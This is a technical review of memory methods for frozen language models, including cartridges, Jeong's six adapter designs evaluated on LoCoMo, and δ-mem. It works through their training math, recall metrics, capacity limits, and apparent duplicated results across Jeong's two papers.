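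Eyuboglu and colleagues matched the quality of reading the whole text with 38.6 times less memory, on average across their benchmarks. The saving was up to 10-fold on LongHealth and up to 100-fold on questions about research papers. Shepard followed the same recipe on LongHealth with weaker results. Training raised accuracy from 48.7% with the untrained starting cache to 59.2%, but no cartridge size met Shepard's accuracy target at tenfold compression. Hardalov and colleagues found that the compression limit depends on the text. Their cartridges for technical support notes lost no accuracy even at 100-fold compression. On company filings full of figures, accuracy fell from 66.8% with the full text to 62.7% at twofold compression and 23.0% at 100-fold. A memory of appointments, prices and phone numbers would probably compress more like the filings.

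Training a good cartridge took Eyuboglu and colleagues about 30 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 processors, because a cartridge has many numbers to train. Llama-3.1-8B stores 65,536 numbers per position, so a cartridge with 512 positions has 33.6 million, more than any of Jeong's adapters, and they all serve a single text. That much training is reasonable for a textbook that many people will ask about, but it is a lot for one person's chat about train times.

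Cartridges also don't change during use, so a growing memory needs either a new cartridge for each session or regular retraining of an old one, and researchers have tested both.

Eyuboglu and colleagues loaded pairs of separately trained cartridges, each made from a different company's annual report, and the model could answer questions that needed both. Hardalov and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with cartridges for 20 patient records. Accuracy was 73.6% with only the right patient's cartridge loaded but dropped to 26.0% with all 20 loaded, on questions where guessing scores 20%. When they trained with other patients' cartridges loaded alongside the relevant one in a quarter of the examples, accuracy with all 20 rose to 77.8%.

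Shepard traced part of the drop to duplicate start-of-text markers. Each cartridge carries its own, but Llama expects exactly one. Eight separately trained cartridges scored 26.25 points lower than one, and deleting the seven extra markers recovered 13.75 of those points. Hardalov and colleagues left such markers in place, so some of their drop may have the same cause, though they used a different model. Shepard also mixed material from other patients into each cartridge's exercises, which did not clearly help. Hardalov and colleagues loaded the other cartridges themselves during training, which may explain their better result. That method is awkward for a memory of conversations, because the later sessions don't exist yet when the first cartridge is trained.

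Retraining has a similar drawback, because the system has to keep the old text, or the exercises made from it, for as long as it keeps updating. Shepard started each round from the previous cartridge and added new records one at a time. Training only on the new record took a fifteenth as much compute as a full-replay round, but after thirteen such updates the cartridge was no better than one that Shepard had never updated. Mixing in half of the old exercises kept accuracy within ten points of a cartridge trained from scratch, the smallest gap the test could detect, and took about half the compute.

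A cartridge can also worsen answers to questions unrelated to its text. Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Cartridges++*, point out that every self-study exercise concerns the stored document, so training never teaches the model to ignore the cartridge when it is irrelevant. With an irrelevant cartridge loaded, their models did worse on general knowledge and on following instructions than with the whole irrelevant document in context. Some answers cited the document as evidence for unrelated facts. Making 5% of the training examples ordinary questions removed much of the damage. So did a filter that unloads the cartridge when a question looks unrelated, which chose correctly more than 90% of the time for both related and unrelated questions. A personal assistant would need one of these fixes, because most messages have little to do with any particular past session.

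### Training only the reader

Jeong trains the adapter only once, so a new text needs no training run. All six designs go through the same two phases.

In phase one, the system replays a conversation from LoCoMo turn by turn, and the write rule updates the bank after each turn. Then a question arrives. The frozen model sees only the question and whatever the read path brings in from the bank, and it predicts the words of the known answer. The loss is high when it gives those words a low probability. Training changes the read parameters $\theta$ by a small step of size $\eta$:

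$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\,\text{loss}\big(D(\text{Read}(Z_t, P)),\, y_t\big)$$

Here $D$ is the frozen decoder, $Z_t$ the encoder's output for the question and $y_t$ the correct answer.

A model made of single numbers shows how the gradient passes through the frozen decoder to the adapter. Let the write rule turn an input $x$ into a state $p = ux$, let the adapter scale it by $a$, and let a frozen weight $w$ produce the output $y = wap$. With $x = 1.5$, $u = 2$, $a = 0.5$ and $w = 2$, the state is 3 and the output is 3. Suppose the right output is 4 and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-4)^2$. Then

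$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (y-4)\,w\,p = -6, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = (y-4)\,w\,a\,x = -1.5$$

A step of size 0.01 moves $a$ from 0.5 to 0.56 and the output from 3 to 3.36. The frozen weight $w$ appears in the gradient for $a$, so it helps determine how far and in which direction $a$ moves, but $w$ stays at 2.

The second gradient shows that changing $u$, the write parameter, would also help. Jeong's training never computes this gradient because it treats the stored state as a constant, so $u$ keeps its starting value. Jeong does this to limit memory use, since carrying the gradient further back would require keeping the intermediate results of every earlier turn.

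In phase two, which Jeong calls conversational learning, the system only applies the write rule. When a user says "I like reading", a few matrix multiplications update the bank. Nothing in this phase measures whether the update was useful. If the model gives a wrong answer in session 3, the adapter keeps reading and writing in the same way.

### Why random write matrices can work

The write matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ therefore keep the random numbers they started with. They are still usable because random matrices roughly preserve distances. If $W$ has independent random entries of a suitable size, then for any two vectors $x$ and $y$

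$$\lVert xW - yW \rVert^2 \approx \lVert x - y \rVert^2$$

For entries drawn from a normal distribution, the typical relative error is $\sqrt{2/k}$, where $k$ is the length of the output vectors. That is about 3% for Flan-T5-XL, where $k$ is 2,048, and 9% for the smaller Hebbian design, where $k$ is 256. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which Jeong cites, extends this to every pair in a large collection, and the required length grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. So if the encoder gives "I like reading" and "I like football" clearly different vectors, the projected vectors will differ by about as much, and a trained reader can learn to tell them apart.

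This guarantee applies only to vectors that pass through the same matrix. The write rule chooses a row by comparing the message after $W_Q$ with the bank after $W_K$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are unrelated random matrices. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the row already holds something similar. The rule sends the same message to the same rows if the bank is the same, but the choice of rows is arbitrary. The Hebbian design has an advantage here because its query matrix is part of the trained reader and can adapt to the random keys.

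The guarantee also stops holding once the rule adds the projected vectors together. After fifty messages, a row is a weighted sum of their vectors, so one sentence about reading may make only a slight difference between two users' rows. A random projection also doesn't separate important messages from unimportant ones. "I like reading" and "OK, thanks" are stored in the bank the same way, although only the first will matter to a later question.

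Jeong's descriptions of the adapter do not fit this account. The introduction to the encoder–decoder paper says that training teaches the adapter to write memory in a usable form, and the description of phase one refers to learning "how to read and write memory effectively". The discussion attributes the better scores of some designs to "learned selective writes". Yet the same paper says that the write matrices receive no updates, and the parameter counts support this. A square matrix for Flan-T5-XL has 2,048 × 2,048 entries, or 4.2 million. That is the whole count for three of the designs, which is enough for one read matrix and no write matrix.

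| Design | Matrices that training changes | GPT-2, as reported | GPT-2, read side only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | One projection | 2.4 million | 0.6 million |
| Parallel cross-attention | Queries, keys, values, output | 4.1 million | 2.4 million |
| Key–value extension | One projection | 2.4 million | 0.6 million |
| Hebbian matrix | Queries, output | 0.8 million | 0.4 million |
| Gated branch | Queries, keys, values, gate | 4.7 million | 2.9 million |
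| Sparse slots | One projection | 1.8 million | 0.6 million |

Jeong's reported GPT-2 counts seem to include the random write matrices, which the last column leaves out. For Flan-T5-XL, the 1.0 to 21.0 million trained weights are 0.03% to 0.7% of the model's 3 billion.

Jeong reports that training carried gradients back over a window of eight turns. But the writes are cut off from the gradient, so no gradient can pass between turns. Either the window had no effect or the code differs from the description.

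### Training the writer as well

Jeong notes that learned write matrices might work better, but would require passing gradients back through the whole conversation. If $\phi$ stands for the write parameters and the question comes after turn $T$, the gradient is a sum over all the turns at which the system wrote:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial L}{\partial P_T}\,\frac{\partial P_T}{\partial P_t}\,\frac{\partial P_t}{\partial \phi}$$

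The last factor is the direct effect of the parameters on the write at turn $t$, and the middle factor measures how much of that write survives until the question.

Suppose a training conversation opens with "I like reading", continues for forty turns about other things and ends with "What do I like?". The system hides everything except the question so that the model can't copy the answer from the text. The model can then answer reliably only if the bank still holds the fact, so the gradient pushes the write matrices towards keeping sentences like this. LiveMem evicts old text during training for this reason, and δ-mem, a system with a much smaller state, also makes its loss depend on the state.

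Jeong's training also hides the earlier text, but the gradient stops at the bank, so this trains only the reader. Even with the text hidden, the reader can lower the loss a little by learning which answers are common in the training data, regardless of what the bank contains. A builder can check for this by giving the model another user's bank and seeing whether its answers get worse.

The resources this training needs depend on whether the memory affects what the system writes next. In Jeong's Flan-T5-XL designs, the encoder usually processes each message without reading from the memory bank, so the gradient can pass from turn to turn only through the write rule. The encoder's output for a 16,000-token LoCoMo conversation takes about 66 MB at 16 bits, so the resources needed for these designs look modest.

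In a decoder-only model, the hidden states written to the bank already depend on the previous bank, and the gradient has to pass through every layer at every turn. For each token, Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers in each layer's hidden state and another 12,288 in its feed-forward step, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Storing both for all 36 layers takes about 1.2 MB per token, or 19 GB for one LoCoMo conversation, not counting the attention step. One of LongMemEval's shorter histories, with 115,000 tokens, would need about 136 GB. Software can discard these numbers and recompute them during the backward pass, which saves memory but slows training.

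Builders often cut the gradient after a fixed number of turns. With a window of eight turns, the memory writer gets a training signal for keeping a fact only if a question about it follows within eight turns. This is a poor match for long-term memory, since 395 of the 639 questions in Jeong's test depend on something said at least 256 turns earlier.

If the bank fades, the writer gets almost no training signal about the facts that are hardest to keep, even when training carries the gradient all the way back. With a decay of 0.95 per turn, a write keeps 0.6% of its strength after 100 turns, and the gradient that reaches it directly shrinks by the same factor. The sparse-slot rule reduces this problem because it leaves unselected rows untouched, so their gradient passes back through those turns at full strength.

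## How much did the first six designs remember?

With the best of Jeong's designs, Flan-T5-XL averaged an F1 of 13.2% on questions about past conversations, compared with 6.4% for the plain model. Jeong calls the experiment a pilot study to find out whether a frozen model can use this kind of memory at all. He deliberately kept it small, with one model, one data set, one graphics processor and one random seed (the number that fixes a run's random starting values).

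### How Jeong measured recall

The test follows the same steps as the training. The system reads a LoCoMo conversation turn by turn, and the model then answers questions with the state as its only record of what the speakers said. The plain model answers the same questions without a state.

Jeong tested on 639 questions, probably those from the last three of LoCoMo's ten conversations. *LoCoMo 数据集说明* (2026), a guide to the data, lists 239, 196 and 204 questions for these, which add up to 639. The three conversations have between 509 and 681 turns each.

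Each design has a small version, with the 64 rows or the 256 by 256 Hebbian matrix described earlier, and a large version, with 640 rows or an 810 by 810 matrix.

Every trained design answers each question twice, once with its state intact and once with the state set to zero. The recall rate is the share of the possible improvement that the state delivers:

$$\rho = \frac{\max(0,\; F1_{\text{state}} - F1_{\text{zero}})}{1 - F1_{\text{zero}}}$$

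If an answer scores 0.5 with the state and 0.2 without it, the state has added 0.3 out of a possible 0.8, so the recall rate is 37.5%. An answer that the state made worse counts as 0. The plain model has no state to remove, so its rate is 0 by definition.

Jeong sorts the questions into five groups by evidence lag, measured from the end of the conversation back to the oldest turn that the question needs, and averages the rates in each group. Jeong then smooths the averages so that recall never rises with lag, giving groups one shared value where their raw averages rise from one group to the next.

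### The scores

The table gives the smoothed recall rates in percent. The last column is a recalculation that counts every question equally, whereas Jeong's mean counts every group equally.

| Design | Memory | 0–31 turns | 32–63 | 64–127 | 128–255 | 256 or more | Jeong's mean | Mean per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | | 28 | 24 | 62 | 130 | 395 | | |
| Cross-attention | Small | 17.85 | 14.65 | 9.02 | 9.02 | 9.02 | 11.91 | 9.6 |
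| Sparse slots | Small | 17.21 | 13.91 | 7.08 | 7.08 | 7.08 | 10.47 | 7.8 |
| Hebbian matrix | Small | 9.51 | 9.51 | 9.23 | 9.23 | 9.23 | 9.34 | 9.3 |
| Gated branch | Small | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Prefix | Small | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| Key–value extension | Small | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Key–value extension | Large | 15.58 | 15.58 | 9.69 | 9.69 | 9.69 | 12.05 | 10.2 |
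| Hebbian matrix | Large | 15.86 | 11.19 | 10.32 | 10.32 | 10.32 | 11.60 | 10.6 |
| Sparse slots | Large | 13.85 | 10.60 | 10.60 | 10.21 | 9.66 | 10.99 | 10.1 |
| Cross-attention | Large | 11.90 | 11.90 | 9.88 | 9.88 | 9.88 | 10.69 | 10.0 |
| Prefix | Large | 10.75 | 10.75 | 9.30 | 9.30 | 9.20 | 9.86 | 9.4 |
| Gated branch | Large | 11.22 | 7.62 | 7.62 | 7.62 | 7.62 | 8.34 | 7.8 |

With the small memory, three designs average 9 to 12% and the other three score at or near zero. With the large memory, all six average 8 to 12%. Jeong concludes that memory size is critical, but designs with richer write rules still do better than simpler ones when the memory is large.

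The differences between the working designs are too small to rank them. The first group has 28 questions, so one perfect answer moves its average by 3.6 points, and cross-attention's 17.85% is equivalent to five perfect answers. Jeong writes that the Hebbian matrix has the best mean with the large memory, but the key–value extension has a higher mean in the table. Making the memory ten times larger did little for designs that already worked. Cross-attention rose from 9.6% to 10.0% per question but fell on Jeong's own mean.

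Jeong also tracked scores over the course of a conversation by asking the model, after each session, every question whose evidence had already appeared. The knowledge score is the average F1 on those questions. After 30 sessions with the small memory, cross-attention scored 11.04%, the Hebbian matrix 10.62%, sparse slots 9.71% and the plain model 5.57%. The other three designs scored 0.17% or less.

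Jeong ranks the designs by how much this score grew after session 1. Sparse slots come first with 9.71 points, followed by the Hebbian matrix with 7.84 and cross-attention with 7.34. But the plain model's score also grew, by 5.57 points, although it has no memory and receives the same input for a given question in every session. Its average can rise only because later sessions add questions that it answers better. Jeong attributes the rise to the growing context in the prompt, which contradicts the rule that the prompt contains only the current turn. The final scores are a better measure, and by that measure the three designs lead the plain model by 4.1 to 5.5 points.

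Jeong expects much stronger results from training the whole model, using models with at least 70 billion weights, adding data and enlarging the bank to millions of rows. According to the paper, a larger bank would not increase the computation per turn. That can't be right for these read paths, because they compare every query with every row. The earlier results on dilution also suggest that a bank of that size would be harder to read.

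### Recall of facts that should have faded

Five of the six designs fade their whole memory by 5% every turn, so a fact mentioned once keeps 19% of its weight after 32 turns, 4% after 64, 0.1% after 128 and about 0.0002% after 256. Yet the designs that worked score between 7% and 10% on questions whose evidence is at least 256 turns old.

If the bank used the model's 16-bit number format, which keeps two to three significant digits, a single mention would be smaller than the rounding error after about 100 turns.

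The smoothing hides an odd pattern in the raw results. In seven of the nine configurations that worked, the last three groups have the same smoothed value. The smoothing produces this only when the raw averages fail to fall, so in these seven the model did at least as well on evidence from 256 or more turns back as on evidence from 64 to 127 turns back. A memory that fades by 5% a turn should do worse on the older evidence.

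Some facts probably come up again. *MemORAI* (2026), which describes a different memory system, notes that LoCoMo's topics "evolve, reappear" during a conversation. Lag is also measured from the oldest turn a question needs, so a question that needs one early and one recent remark counts as old. But a fact keeps at least a tenth of its weight only if it comes up again in the last 45 turns, about two sessions of 25 to 30 turns each. This can explain some old facts, though hardly enough to make the curves flat.

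Infrequent row updates can explain the sparse-slot design's retention. It updates 8 of its 64 rows per turn, so if the choice were random, 256 turns would change a given row about 32 times and leave a fact with roughly a fifth of its starting weight. The other designs fade all stored content at every turn. The small Hebbian matrix has the flattest curve of the working designs. Jeong attributes this to strong resistance to overwriting, but nothing in the matrix's write rule provides such resistance, and its limit on total size can only shrink old content further.

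### What else the recall rate can pick up

A trained reader can raise the recall rate without using anything specific to the conversation. The banks of different conversations are similar because each is a blend of ordinary chat messages. Training can teach the reader to turn what they share into a fixed prompt, such as one that makes the model answer in a few words or with a date. Setting the state to zero removes this prompt along with any real memories, and the recall rate includes the whole resulting loss, even the part that comes from removing the prompt. A fixed prompt works equally well at every lag, so it would also produce flat curves.

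F1 gives partial credit for this kind of guess. About one in six LoCoMo questions is about time. One example in the guide to LoCoMo asks when a speaker named Caroline went to a support group, and the answer is "7 May 2023". The guess "8 June 2023" matches one of the three words in that answer, so it gets an F1 of 0.33.

A model can raise its score even more easily on LoCoMo's 446 trick questions, which have no answer in the conversation. Jeong's total of 639 questions matches the three conversations only if it includes the trick questions. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) describes the usual scoring, which gives full marks to any reply containing "no information available". If Jeong scored them this way, a model that learned to give this reply to two in five trick questions would reach a recall rate of about 9% without remembering anything.

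Jeong could have tested how much of the recall is real by asking the same questions with the banks swapped between the test conversations, which needs no retraining. If the model did as well with the wrong conversation's bank, the state would be working as a prompt. Jeong correctly writes that any recall above zero must come from the state, but the state contains more than facts about one conversation.

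Comparing a trained adapter with an untrained one would not show how much a design remembered. *Memorilla* includes such a comparison, in which an agent plays text adventure games with its full history in view. The agent won 18.6% of games without memory tokens, 15.3% with tokens from an untrained memory module and 24.2% with tokens from a trained one. This shows that extra tokens alone don't help, but a fixed prompt learned in training would pass the same test without remembering anything.

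The rule that negative effects count as 0 inflates the recall rate as well. Suppose the state has no useful content and only changes the answers at random, so that F1 rises by 0.3 on a tenth of the questions and falls by 0.3 on another tenth. The true effect is zero, but the average gain with the losses clipped is 3 points, and dividing by the headroom can only raise it. Jeong's other figures make it possible to estimate the size of this effect. They give the difference between each design and the plain model, with the state intact and with it zeroed, and adding the plain model's 6.44% turns these into F1 scores:

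| Design | Small, state zeroed | Small, state intact | Large, state zeroed | Large, state intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 3.05 | 13.20 | 3.05 | 11.53 |
| Sparse slots | 4.06 | 12.19 | 2.21 | 11.66 |
| Hebbian matrix | 3.05 | 9.54 | 3.05 | 11.90 |
| Gated branch | 3.05 | 0.14 | 3.05 | 8.27 |
| Prefix | 4.06 | 0.02 | 2.21 | 10.44 |
| Key–value extension | 4.06 | 0.00 | 2.21 | 12.70 |

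With the large memory, the state raises the gated branch's F1 by 5.2 points, but the branch's mean recall rate is 8.3%. Clipping accounts for most of the difference. For the other working designs, the recall rate and the F1 gain differ by 1 to 3 points, so most of their recall rate reflects a real change in the answers.

With their memories zeroed, all the designs score 2.4 to 4.2 points below the plain model's 6.44%, probably because of the blank entries described earlier under safe startup. The recall rate leaves out this drop because it compares each design only with its own zeroed version. With the large memory, all six designs still score higher than the plain model, by 1.8 points for the gated branch and 6.3 for the key–value extension.

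Jeong's experiment also has no condition that shows Flan-T5-XL the relevant part of the conversation, so it isn't clear how well the model could answer the questions with a perfect memory. Its F1 might rise to 90% or only to 30%, which makes the 13.2% hard to interpret.

### Why three designs failed with the small memory

With their state intact, the prefix, the key–value extension and the gated branch scored between 0.00% and 0.14%, compared with 3% to 4% with the state zeroed, so the full bank was disrupting the model. An average of 0.00% over 639 questions means that the model's answers shared almost no words with the correct ones. Jeong says that these designs failed because their small banks could not sustain a useful state, but a bank that has only lost its facts should leave the model scoring about the same as it does with the state zeroed.

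Jeong's paper attributes the success of the other three designs to more selective writing. But the write matrices are random in every design, and cross-attention uses the same write rule as the three designs that failed.

The paper on GPT-2 instead credits the way the successful designs feed memory into the model. Sparse slots contradict this, because they succeeded with the same read path as the key–value extension, which failed. The gated branch is a problem for both accounts. It has the same write rule as cross-attention and computes the same readout, with a gate in place of a single strength setting. It should be able to do nearly everything cross-attention does, but it scored 0.15% where cross-attention scored 11.91%. Each design was run only once, so an unlucky training run could explain the difference.

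The length of the stored vectors may also matter. A LoCoMo message has about 27 tokens, which the shared write rule divides among the rows, so each of 64 rows receives on average $27/64 = 0.42$ of a token's vector per turn. At a decay of 0.95, these contributions can build up to

$$\frac{0.42}{1 - 0.95} \approx 8.4$$

token vectors, if they all point in a similar direction and the random matrices preserve length. With 640 rows, the figure is 0.84, which is close to the length of the vectors that the frozen decoder normally reads. The small banks may therefore have failed because their rows were too long, and the larger banks may have worked because they spread the same content more thinly.

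Oversized readouts could explain most of the results. The Hebbian matrix and the sparse slots both worked at the small size, and both have limits on their growth. The matrix can't grow beyond length 1, and each slot is a weighted average that stays within the range of what the rule writes to it. Cross-attention has a trained strength setting that can turn down an oversized readout. The gated branch is again the exception, since its gate could do the same. Rerunning the small designs with rows rescaled to a normal length would show whether capacity was ever the problem.

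### The same figures for GPT-2

Jeong's second paper repeats the experiment with GPT-2, in the version with 124 million weights. For each design, it reports the lowest recall score among the five lag groups. In the smoothed Flan-T5-XL results, the lowest score is always the one for evidence at least 256 turns old. The two sets of numbers are identical:

| Design | Flan-T5-XL, small | GPT-2, small | Flan-T5-XL, large | GPT-2, large |
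|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0.02 | 0.02 | 9.20 | 9.20 |
| Cross-attention | 9.02 | 9.02 | 9.88 | 9.88 |
| Key–value extension | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.69 | 9.69 |
| Hebbian matrix | 9.23 | 9.23 | 10.32 | 10.32 |
| Gated branch | 0.09 | 0.09 | 7.62 | 7.62 |
| Sparse slots | 7.08 | 7.08 | 9.66 | 9.66 |

Both papers also report the same knowledge-growth scores for all six designs and for the plain model (5.57), which brings the number of matching figures to 19.

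Two different models could not plausibly produce the same numbers. GPT-2 works with vectors of 768 numbers instead of 2,048, and Jeong rebuilt the read paths for it, rephrased the questions, and changed the batch size and the rule for ending training. The GPT-2 paper also uses a different metric, the plain difference in F1 without dividing by the headroom, so the example above would score 30% instead of 37.5%. Even a single model would get the same number on both metrics only if its zeroed version scored 0 on every question where the state helped.

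The definition of the knowledge score also changed. The GPT-2 paper describes it as the improvement over the plain model. The plain model would score 0 by that definition, but the table lists its score as 5.57.

The most likely explanation is that one set of results ended up in both papers. The results probably belong to Flan-T5-XL, because the drop in performance from an empty memory fits Jeong's implementation for that model, which adds the readout as extra encoder positions. Jeong has promised to release the GPT-2 code and the trained adapters, which would let others check.

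For now, the GPT-2 paper provides no evidence that the six designs work in a decoder-only model, and these numbers don't support its conclusion that this kind of memory suits all the major transformer families. The duplication also makes the first paper less reliable, because readers can't confirm which run its figures came from. Evidence for giving current chat models this kind of memory therefore has to come from other systems.

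## How small can a continually updated memory be?

In *δ-mem*, released in May 2026, Lei, Zhang and colleagues gave each layer of a frozen model a state of only 64 numbers, and the model's scores on several memory benchmarks rose. They tested the system mainly on Qwen3-4B. By comparison, Jeong's small bank for GPT-2 has 49,152 numbers.

### Reading and writing an 8 by 8 matrix

The state of a layer is a matrix $S$ with eight rows and eight columns. For each token, the adapter shrinks the layer's hidden state $x_t$, which has 2,560 numbers in Qwen3-4B, to three vectors of eight numbers:

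$$q_t = \text{norm}(\tanh(W_q x_t)), \qquad k_t = \text{norm}(\tanh(W_k x_t)), \qquad v_t = W_v x_t$$

Here "norm" rescales a vector to length 1. The query $q_t$ is used to look something up in the state, and the key $k_t$ and value $v_t$ describe what to store there for the token. All three are separate from the frozen layer's queries, keys and values. The lookup is one multiplication, $r_t = S_{t-1}q_t$, and takes the same amount of computation however long the history is.

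Two trained matrices turn the readout $r_t$ into corrections. One correction changes the layer's attention query $Q_t$, and the other changes the output of the attention step:

$$\tilde{Q}_t = Q_t + 2\,W_Q^{\Delta}\, r_t, \qquad \text{output}_t = \text{Attn}(\tilde{Q}_t, K, V) + 2\,W_O^{\Delta}\, r_t$$

The query correction shifts the layer's attention among the tokens in its context, while the output correction adds a vector to the attention result whatever those tokens are. Both resemble LoRA's $BAx$, but δ-mem puts the state $S$ between the two thin matrices, adding roughly $BSAx$, so the correction changes with $S$. However, $r_t$ has only eight numbers, so in each layer the state can change the output only along eight directions, which are fixed by training.

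Once the layer has computed its output, the adapter writes the token into the state:

$$S_t = \text{Diag}(1-\beta_t)\,S_{t-1} + \text{Diag}(\beta_t)\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top, \qquad \beta_t = \sigma(W_\beta x_t + b)$$

The gate $\beta_t$ has eight numbers between 0 and 1, one for each row of $S$. The state already returns the value $S_{t-1}k_t$ for this key, so the adapter writes only the difference between the new value and the old one. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) traces this delta rule to Widrow and Hoff (1960). Apart from the forgetting factor $1-\beta_t$, each write is one step of gradient descent on the error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Sk_t - v_t\rVert^2$. The formula gives that step directly, so the system needs no backward pass through the model.

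Lei and colleagues train the write matrices as well as the read matrices, whereas Jeong left the write matrices random. They used 2,219 examples from QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. The system writes the source text $C$ into the state, giving $S_C$, and then shows the frozen model only the question and the words of the answer so far:

$$L = -\sum_j \log p(y_j \mid \text{question},\, y_{<j},\, S_C)$$

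As in Jeong's training, the adapter can still lower this loss a little without using the stored text. One pass through the examples in batches of 32 is about 70 updates, and none of the examples is a conversation.

The team tested three versions of the memory. The per-token version updates the state at every token, which captures fine detail but also lets formatting symbols and stock phrases overwrite the state. The per-message version averages the hidden states of a message and writes once. The four-state version keeps four matrices in each layer, each with its own projections, and joins their readouts, so that different matrices can store different kinds of information.

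### Replacing an old fact

Suppose a user says "I like reading" and months later says "I've given up reading for hiking". If the adapter gives both remarks the same key $k$, of length 1, the state should now return "hiking" for that key.

Adding each key–value pair to the matrix, as in Jeong's Hebbian design, returns the sum of both values. The pure delta rule, with $\beta = 1$ and no forgetting, removes the old value as it writes the new one. δ-mem does something in between. Since $k^\top k = 1$, reading the key back after the write gives

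$$S_t k = (1-\beta)\,S_{t-1}k + \beta\,(v_{\text{new}} - S_{t-1}k) = (1-2\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta\,v_{\text{new}}$$

For an unrelated fact, whose key is perpendicular to $k$, the correction term vanishes and only the factor $1-\beta$ remains.

| Write rule | What the key returns after the second remark | What is left of an unrelated fact |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.0 reading + 1.0 hiking | 100% |
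| Delta rule, β = 1, no forgetting | 1.0 hiking | 100% |
| δ-mem, β = 0.1 | 0.8 reading + 0.1 hiking | 90% |
| δ-mem, β = 0.5 | 0.5 hiking | 50% |
| δ-mem, β = 0.9 | −0.8 reading + 0.9 hiking | 10% |

δ-mem subtracts the old value twice, once through forgetting and once through the error term. The only setting that removes it cleanly is $\beta = 0.5$, which also halves everything else in those rows. Above 0.5 the old value comes back with its sign reversed.

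Repetition can also weaken a stored fact. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), a review of this family of methods, notes that the delta rule leaves the memory unchanged when the key already returns the right value. With δ-mem's gate, repeating a remark multiplies the strength of a fact stored at full strength by $1-\beta$, and further repetition brings it to half strength, the equilibrium of the formula above.

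Other recent rules avoid this by using separate gates. Li, Ding and colleagues (*Gated Slot Attention-2*, 2026) describe a version called Gated DeltaNet-2, which has one gate for forgetting, one for erasing at the current key and one for writing. With forgetting turned off and the other two gates open, it replaces a value exactly and does not change facts with perpendicular keys. Liu and colleagues use this rule in LiveMem.

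### Room for eight keys

Two facts don't interfere with each other if their keys are perpendicular, but an eight-dimensional space has room for only eight mutually perpendicular keys. A ninth key must overlap with at least one of the first eight by 0.35 or more, where 1 means the keys are identical. More generally, *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) argues that a matrix memory with $d$-dimensional keys starts to make retrieval errors after $d$ associations.

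The delta rule can't prevent this interference. Suppose the keys for the user's hobby and the user's diet overlap by 0.6. After the pure delta rule stores the hobby and then the diet, the diet's key returns the diet's value exactly, but the hobby's key returns 0.64 times the hobby's value plus 0.6 times the diet's. Hartl and colleagues propose a rule that disturbs a stored pair only if both its key and its value overlap with those of the new pair, which makes collisions rarer in a matrix of the same size.

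δ-mem's forgetting lowers the practical limit further. If eight facts with perpendicular keys arrive one after another and each opens the gate to 0.5, the newest has a strength of 0.5 and the oldest 0.004. A gate of one eighth gives the oldest its best chance, but then the strengths run from 0.125 down to 0.05. Training can amplify a weak readout, but it can't restore the balance between old facts and new ones. The gate also works on rows, and each row holds one number from every stored value, so the adapter can't protect one fact while it lets another fade.

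How quickly a fact fades depends on the write schedule. For a fact to keep half its strength over a LoCoMo conversation of 16,000 tokens, a per-token gate would have to average about 0.00004 afterward. With one write per message, the gate could average about 0.001. The trained gate can stay nearly closed on unimportant text, but every later fact that opens it weakens the earlier ones.

The total size depends on how many layers hold a state. One adapter module has four 2,560-by-8 matrices for the query, key, value and gate, plus an 8-by-4,096 matrix for the query correction and an 8-by-2,560 matrix for the output correction. With the gate's eight offsets, that makes 135,176 numbers. Multiplying by Qwen3-4B's 36 layers gives 4.87 million, which matches the count that Lei and colleagues report, so every layer has its own state. The four-state version has four times as many trained numbers, 19.47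 million.

δ-mem's complete state is 64 numbers in each of 36 layers, or 2,304 in total, which is 1/32 of what the same model's attention cache uses for a single token. LiveMem's state on a model of the same size is 8,192 times larger. If every layer stored eight different facts, δ-mem would have room for 288, but each would be stored as eight numbers that the frozen model would somehow have to turn back into words.

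### Scores with the text in view

The table compares the plain model with the three write schedules. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and most HotpotQA questions require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Plain Qwen3-4B | Per token | Per message | Four states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
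| IFEval | 81.89 | 82.99 | 81.70 | 81.52 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 39.39 | 40.40 | 41.41 | 37.37 |
| HotpotQA, exact match | 42.35 | 49.41 | 49.22 | 46.86 |
| MemoryAgentBench | 29.54 | 36.48 | 37.84 | 38.85 |
| – learning a task from examples | 26.14 | 40.64 | 50.50 | 47.29 |
| – understanding whole books | 47.08 | 46.08 | 43.02 | 41.55 |
| LoCoMo, F1 | 40.79 | 46.53 | 47.05 | 49.12 |
| Average, as reported | 46.79 | 51.66 | 51.44 | 50.74 |

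The headline per-token average of 51.66% seems to be a mistake, because its five scores average 51.16%. The other columns' averages match the reported figures when recomputed, so the per-message version has the best average, 4.65 points above the plain model.

Scores on IFEval and GPQA-Diamond barely change. On GPQA-Diamond, the largest difference is four of 198 questions. The only clear loss is on whole-book questions, where all three versions score below the plain model, by up to 5.5 points. These questions count little toward MemoryAgentBench's average. Qwen3-8B also loses up to 3.6 points on them, while SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, gains 7 to 11.

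The model could still see the history in these tests. Plain Qwen3-4B scores 40.79% on LoCoMo in the table, but only 3.49% when the conversation is missing. Liu and colleagues also found that the released test code puts as much of the history as fits into the prompt and cuts off the oldest part. The table therefore mostly shows how the state helps a model use text already in its prompt. On HotpotQA the articles are short enough to stay in the prompt, yet the state still raises the exact-match score by up to 7 points.

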